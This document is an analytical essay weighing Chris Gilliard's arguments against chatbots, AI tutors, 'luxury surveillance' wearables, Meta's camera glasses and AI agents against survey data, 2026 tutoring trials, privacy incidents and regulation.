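In the 2025 interview, Gilliard, who has never used ChatGPT, drew on Black history to argue against chatbots. He recalled that it was once illegal to teach Black people to read, and that within recent memory a Black person could not borrow a library book. Now, he said, a small group of very rich people were offering a machine "that'll give you the one answer", so nobody would need to read. He was surprised that so many academics had welcomed it.

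Gilliard introduced the argument by mentioning a study, "I think out of U of M", which he said showed that marginalized and minoritized people were much less likely to trust generative AI. The best match is a University of Michigan survey led by Oliver Haimson. According to the university's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers asked 742 people about AI in general, not generative AI. Nonbinary and transgender people had the most negative views. Women were also more negative than men, and disabled people were more negative than nondisabled people.

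Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, wrote that people of color, and Black participants in particular, viewed AI more positively than white participants, which is the opposite of what Gilliard suggested. Haimson called the finding surprising and cautioned that it does not mean AI works well for Black communities. These views may reflect "a pragmatic or hopeful openness" to what the technology could do.

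Gilliard may have meant another University of Michigan survey, *Feeling unheard* (2025), which reported that minorities and people with disabilities were less comfortable with emotion AI, software that claims to read people's feelings. That survey fits his description better but concerns a different technology.

Results from other surveys are also mixed. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), non-white participants trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Black respondents tended to worry more that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. People can hope to benefit from a technology and still expect some institutions to misuse it. Gilliard's historical argument does not depend on the survey, since people may welcome a product that later weakens a skill their grandparents fought for, but he cannot use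 general distrust among Black Americans to support it.

The argument depends on whether chatbots replace reading. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. One group had only textbook material, another had to read on its own before using an AI tutor, and a third could use the tutor freely. The tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. This is evidence against the strongest form of Gilliard's claim, although preparing for a single exam is very different from years of asking a chatbot for summaries.

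### Two trials of AI tutors

Larger trials in 2026 tested the promise Arizona State had made. Ghahramani (2026) announced the first for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Google and its partner, Fab AI, enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms across 12 junior secondary schools (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). They randomly assigned half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs. An outside company wrote the tests.

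Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Google equated the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is high partly because students there usually gain little in a year.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started above average. If that increase is constant, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledged that new educational tools often widen gaps in achievement and said it wanted to narrow them.

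*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, an online practice program, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. According to the abstract, the assignment raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that "most students don't use it" the way a keen student who wants a good tutor would.

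In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded the program, chose to emphasize the estimated gain of 0.14 from a full year of active participation. His organization had no part in the study. The higher figure is useful for judging what steady practice might achieve, but a school's results depend on how much its students actually use the program. LA School Report described another AI tutoring program that, like Khanmigo, was little used. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though the plan called for two half-hour sessions.

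The trials partly support Gilliard's doubts about benefits, but the Sierra Leone result is evidence that AI tutors can help in schools where qualified teachers are scarce. Teachers ran those lessons, so the trial does not support replacing a college's composition staff with AI. Gilliard's doubt about leveling the playing field has the strongest support, because the largest gains in Sierra Leone went to students who were already ahead.

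Neither result addresses his argument about surveillance. In Sierra Leone, Google recorded and analyzed every student conversation, 113,344 messages in all. It had approval from an ethics committee, consent from parents and agreement from students, and it removed identifying details before the analysis. Those protections are better than Gilliard expected from an ordinary college, where a chatbot may be part of a course. On the 2024 podcast, Hanna relayed a former charter school teacher's account of pupils who wrote about mental health crises and trouble at home in classroom software they had to use. A chatbot tutor could collect the same private information from those pupils even if it raised their mathematics scores.

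## AI glasses, wearables and the case for refusing them

Gilliard uses the term "luxury surveillance" for cases where people pay for devices that track them and see the tracking as a benefit. He and David Golumbia, a digital studies scholar at Virginia Commonwealth University, set out the idea in *Luxury Surveillance*, published in Real Life in 2021. They contrasted it with imposed surveillance, which people would avoid if they could.

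### An Apple Watch and an ankle monitor

Gilliard and Golumbia begin with a GPS tracker that straps to an arm or a leg. Some people will pay hundreds of dollars for a sleek one, while someone on parole or awaiting an immigration hearing may have to wear a bulky one and pay for it too. Both versions send intimate data about the wearer to a company's servers. Gilliard told the University of Virginia's law school in early 2023 that he had a running joke that one of the two devices collects a lot more data, "but it's the Apple Watch". The data the watch can collect includes heart readings, which a parole officer could not gather without a warrant.

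Gilliard (2022) brought the idea to a wider audience in *Amazon and the Rise of ‘Luxury Surveillance’*, published in The Atlantic, where he imagined a morning arranged by Amazon. A bedside device that has monitored the sleeper all night brightens the room, a speaker announces a delivery of supplements, and an app shows doorbell video of overturned garbage cans. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2022), he called such devices "mechanisms of control" and compared them to SmartLINK, a monitoring app that some immigrants must use while they await hearings.

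The comparison is accurate about the sensors but less so about the wearer's position, and camera glasses complicate it further.

| | Ankle monitor | Smartwatch | Camera glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on it | A court or agency | The wearer | The wearer or an employer |
| Whom it mainly records | The wearer | The wearer | People near the wearer |
| Cost of taking it off | Possibly jail | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, unless an employer requires it |

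Gilliard and Golumbia accept that choice matters, since their two terms depend on it. But they argue that when some people choose surveillance, it becomes easier to impose on others. Their best example is the workplace wellness program, in which an employer pays a bonus to staff who share health data. Anyone who declines misses the bonus, and the employer can cite the high participation as proof that employees want the program.

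The argument is stronger for cameras than for ankle monitors, which courts were using long before anyone could buy an Apple Watch. After someone egged Gilliard's car, a neighbor offered to send doorbell video to the police. Gilliard declined because he assumed a child had done it and thought the police could do far more damage than the eggs. The neighbor had bought the doorbell for his own house, but it could have brought the police to someone else's child. In the 2022 essay, Gilliard concluded that to buy into these products is to "tacitly support their associated harms" (quoted in IAPP's *Op-ed*, 2022). That criticism seems harsh when applied to people who only count their steps, though it is fair for owners of street-facing cameras.

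The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave 2025 as the publication date of Gilliard's MIT Press book on the idea, but in July 2026 Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology still listed it as forthcoming.

### How the bargain changed

In November 2025, Gilliard told Navaroli that technology companies had changed what they offer. They used to offer a service in return for being allowed to "surveil you a little bit". He said this was always a lie, because the surveillance was never little. Data brokers sold lists with categories such as parents whose child had just died of cancer, and Facebook's tracking code ran on doctors' websites. With generative AI, he said, "the surveillance is the benefit". Companies now promise that a device will improve its owner's life if it can watch them sleep, listen to them talk to their partner and record them as they travel.

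The change partly predates generative AI. Fitbit was already selling tracking as the benefit when Gilliard and Golumbia wrote in 2021. But a step counter needs only one kind of data, while an assistant that is supposed to help with anything can use almost everything its owner does. This also rules out one possible remedy, a paid version without surveillance. Gilliard recalled that people used to ask Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, why they couldn't pay for one. Facebook could have built it, since people can exchange messages and photographs without being tracked, but a device meant to remember its owner's day has to record it.

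Gilliard and Golumbia also wrote that data is the main reason these devices exist and that predicting and controlling behavior is "where the real money is". They gave no figures, and the devices themselves bring in revenue. Meta's camera glasses start at about $250, and a model with a built-in display was priced at $799 when Gilliard discussed it with Marx (2025), in *Smart Glasses Are Ushering In an Antisocial World*. These prices don't show whether data is the main motive, because a company can profit from both the hardware and the data.

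Owners have reason to worry, whatever the motive. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, covered a lawsuit over human access to footage from the glasses, which Meta had advertised as designed for privacy. Workers who label such footage had reportedly seen people undressing.

### Workers who cannot refuse

Gilliard told Navaroli that video glasses, such as Meta's Ray-Bans, were the luxury surveillance product that bothered him most. He thought they existed mainly to normalize constant surveillance and "lower the barrier" to harassment.

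He then turned to Amazon's workers, imagining that most of them would be unable to refuse the glasses the company was developing for them. Axon, known for police body cameras, was selling cameras for shop and hospital staff. Such a camera can protect its wearer, since a nurse who has been attacked might welcome a recording. But her employer would normally control the footage and could also use it to check how long she spent with each patient. At UVA Law, Gilliard raised a similar problem with police cameras. He granted that footage had sometimes helped people seek justice, but said that police had found many ways around it.

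Until recently, limited staff time gave workers some protection. Suppose 200 hospital employees wear cameras for eight-hour shifts. They produce 1,600 hours of video a day, and another 200 people would have to work full shifts just to watch it. Gilliard pointed out that nobody has ever watched untold hours of police footage for this reason. Generative AI removes the obstacle in three steps:

1. Software turns the speech in each recording into text.
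2. A model that can interpret pictures writes a description of what each stretch of video shows.
3. A manager types a question, such as which employees complained about their pay, and gets back the matching clips.

Answering a question from the same recordings would once have taken weeks of viewing but now takes minutes. An employer that installed a camera to deter assaults can therefore use it to look for union organizers, without any new equipment.

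Searches can also be wrong. Gilliard lives in or near Detroit, where police arrested two people after facial recognition misidentified them. In one case, he said, the man learned that software was involved only because an officer accidentally mentioned it. If a search wrongly flagged an employee, that person might never learn why a manager had become suspicious.

### AI agents

Gilliard also raised a concern about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. He was skeptical that they would ever "fully work", but said that if they did, the extent of their surveillance would be "unprecedented". He credited the surveillance concern to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

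AI agents now work, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gilliard's doubt that they work has not held up, so he can no longer argue that people would be giving up their privacy for a product that doesn't work.

But his warning has become more important. Someone who asks an agent to arrange dinner with three friends may give it access to a calendar, private messages, a location and a payment card. The messages include words written by the friends, who haven't agreed to this. People would soon stop using an agent that kept booking the wrong night, but they are likely to give a reliable one more access over time.

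Whether the surveillance is unprecedented depends on those permissions. An agent that repairs code in one folder doesn't need to read anyone's mail, and a careful user can approve access one task at a time. Gilliard described the most intrusive kind of agent, and he is right that convenience pushes people toward it.

### Sales, misuse and regulation in 2026

EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before (Kumar, *When Convenience Meets Surveillance*, 2026). *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (CIVICUS LENS, 2026) puts Meta's share of the world market at about 76 percent.

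The best demonstration of what a wearer can do came in 2024, when two Harvard students filmed strangers with Meta's glasses. *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how the students ran the faces through PimEyes, a face search engine, and looked up the results in public databases to get names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses. They approached several of the people and confirmed the details in conversation.

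In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year, and EPIC (2026) asked federal and state regulators to stop it. In April, EPIC joined more than 70 organizations in an open letter urging Meta to publicly drop the plan.

Several cases of alleged or actual covert filming followed. French prosecutors are investigating online videos of women filmed without their knowledge. In Boston, witnesses told police in August that a man had recorded children at a spray pool with a phone and camera sunglasses. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to 69 charges, and no court has ruled on them. In CJR's *Always On* (2026), a journalist accompanied Jonathan Choe, a correspondent for the conservative group Turning Point USA, around Los Angeles. Choe used a phone and a drone in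 the suburbs but switched to Meta's sunglasses as they approached Skid Row, where many homeless people live. This fits Gilliard's view that surveillance reaches the most vulnerable people first.

These cases do not show how many of the seven million buyers film people secretly, and counting them is hard because successful covert filming goes unnoticed. Meta's main safeguard is a light that turns on during recording, but The Irish Times (2026) reported in August that countless online tutorials explained how to disable it. Meta had acted against covert recording a month earlier, while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). The tutorials show that some owners want to hide the light, but some of the methods may no longer work.

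In Europe, the German organization HateAid has filed a complaint against Meta, and Norway is considering regulation. On 13 October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published an eight-page paper on what the glasses mean for the people they film. The board also commissioned *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a sociologist's interview study that does not represent the board's official position. Bruna found that people were using the glasses to monitor one another, both to anticipate misconduct and to collect evidence of it, and that the watchers and the watched were increasingly the same people. That overlap complicates Gilliard's division between those who buy surveillance and those who endure it.

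### The case for refusal

Gilliard calls himself an abolitionist about many of these products. He told UVA Law that policy discussions usually focus on making a technology less harmful, but he thinks some technologies are "best smashed into bits". He compared the usual approach to a restaurant that poisons its customers and then advertises a new version that "poisons 20% fewer people".

Gilliard answers people who say a ban is impossible by pointing out that governments have a long history of banning things. Navaroli quoted his remark to the Washington Post that no one looks at asbestos and says "We can't outlaw chemistry", but people look at facial recognition and say "You can't outlaw math". This is a good reply, because a legislature can forbid one use of a science without forbidding the science. But the comparison does not show which products deserve a ban. Asbestos fibers harm the lungs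 whatever the builder intended, while the harm from a camera depends much more on who uses it and how.

Gilliard extends the argument to chatbots. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Golumbia, who has since died, published "ChatGPT Should Not Exist". Gilliard told Navaroli that it drew a lot of criticism but had "turned out to be the right call". In *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future*, Gilliard (2023) responds to posts by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman had looked forward to AI medical advisers for people who can't afford care. Gilliard foresaw poor people getting a chatbot that made frequent mistakes and low-income students getting a "bullshit engine" for a tutor. Altman also wanted ChatGPT to adopt whatever politics a user preferred, and Gilliard replied that this would include the politics of fascists and racists.

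The point about politics is still serious. The prediction about tutoring has held up less well, given the results from Sierra Leone. Anyone who claims that a product should not exist has to weigh such gains against the harm, and Gilliard did not do this when he endorsed Golumbia's title.

He also recalled Emily Bender, the linguist whose podcast he had joined in 2024, saying that people should view generative AI as they view plastic and avoid it when they can. He added that plastic is now in our bodies and at the bottom of the ocean. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, Bender argues that refusing AI still has an effect because it is not yet as deeply embedded as plastic, which is now very expensive to live without because so much depends on it. She writes that "the goal isn't a full ban" and that she wants to make "no" a workable answer. Gilliard shares that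 aim but also wants some products gone.

Gilliard practices the kind of refusal Bender describes. He says he will never use ChatGPT. He also keeps his face out of photographs and video interviews when he can, and a Washington Post profile of him almost did not run because of it. He told Navaroli that he refuses partly because he is in a position to, and that he hopes it makes refusing easier for others.

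### Objections and replies

Disabled people have some of the best reasons to want AI glasses. The glasses can read a street sign or a medicine label aloud to a blind person who is holding a cane and a bag. Gilliard generally answers claims of legitimate use by saying that someone can use an AK rifle as a doorstop, but "that's not what it's for". That answer doesn't work here, because the glasses are partly for describing what is in front of the wearer, and a blind person has few equally convenient substitutes. Disabled people in Haimson's survey were wary of AI, but a ban on the glasses would take a useful tool from those who want it.

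Processing data on the device would address part of Gilliard's complaint, and he has accepted the principle. At UVA Law he said there was a huge difference between a home camera that saves to a server in the basement and one that involves Amazon and the police. He also told Navaroli that a fitness device would be "nice" if it did not send its data to a company that passed it to an authoritarian government. Local processing would protect the owners of watches and sleep trackers well, but it would do much less for a stranger filmed by someone wearing AI glasses, because the wearer could still save the video and post it.

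*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes rules aimed at one technology. It calls for governments to punish misuse under existing laws and for Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law. The Boston case shows that prosecutors can already bring charges over alleged covert filming. It also shows the limit of that approach, because the charges came only after bystanders noticed the man. Collins adds that American law still focuses on recording and consent, while the Harvard students' method depended on identifying people.

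Gilliard's poisoned restaurant analogy is a poor answer to Ambrose, since most uses of a camera harm nobody. The open letter asking Meta to leave facial recognition out of its glasses suggests a better one. A law requiring this would make it harder for wearers to look up a stranger's name, while still letting blind wearers hear descriptions of a room. It would not prevent covert filming or stop a determined user from identifying someone with a separate search engine.

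Gilliard hopes that people will shame wearers of camera glasses as they did with Google Glass, an earlier pair from Google, but so far sales have risen instead. He admitted to Navaroli that he used to ask "Who wants this?" and that some people evidently do. Seven million purchases reflect only what the buyers wanted, though. The people they film had no say, and neither do workers whose employers require a camera. Zuckerberg has suggested that AI glasses are inevitable by comparing them to the smartphone, but rising sales don't make them so. Gilliard noted in 2023 that people were abandoning voice assistants, even though Amazon had at one point been practically giving them away.

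Much of Gilliard's argument does not depend on having used ChatGPT, though he does not know what it looks like. Researchers can study who must wear ankle monitors without wearing one, and a person filmed by a stranger's glasses knows something about them that the wearer does not. People who never open the product can also examine evidence about data collection, misuse and learning. Firsthand use matters more for judging what a system can do. In 2023 Gilliard called ChatGPT "a super complex autocomplete", and more than two years later he still doubted that agents would fully work, a view that regular use might have corrected sooner.
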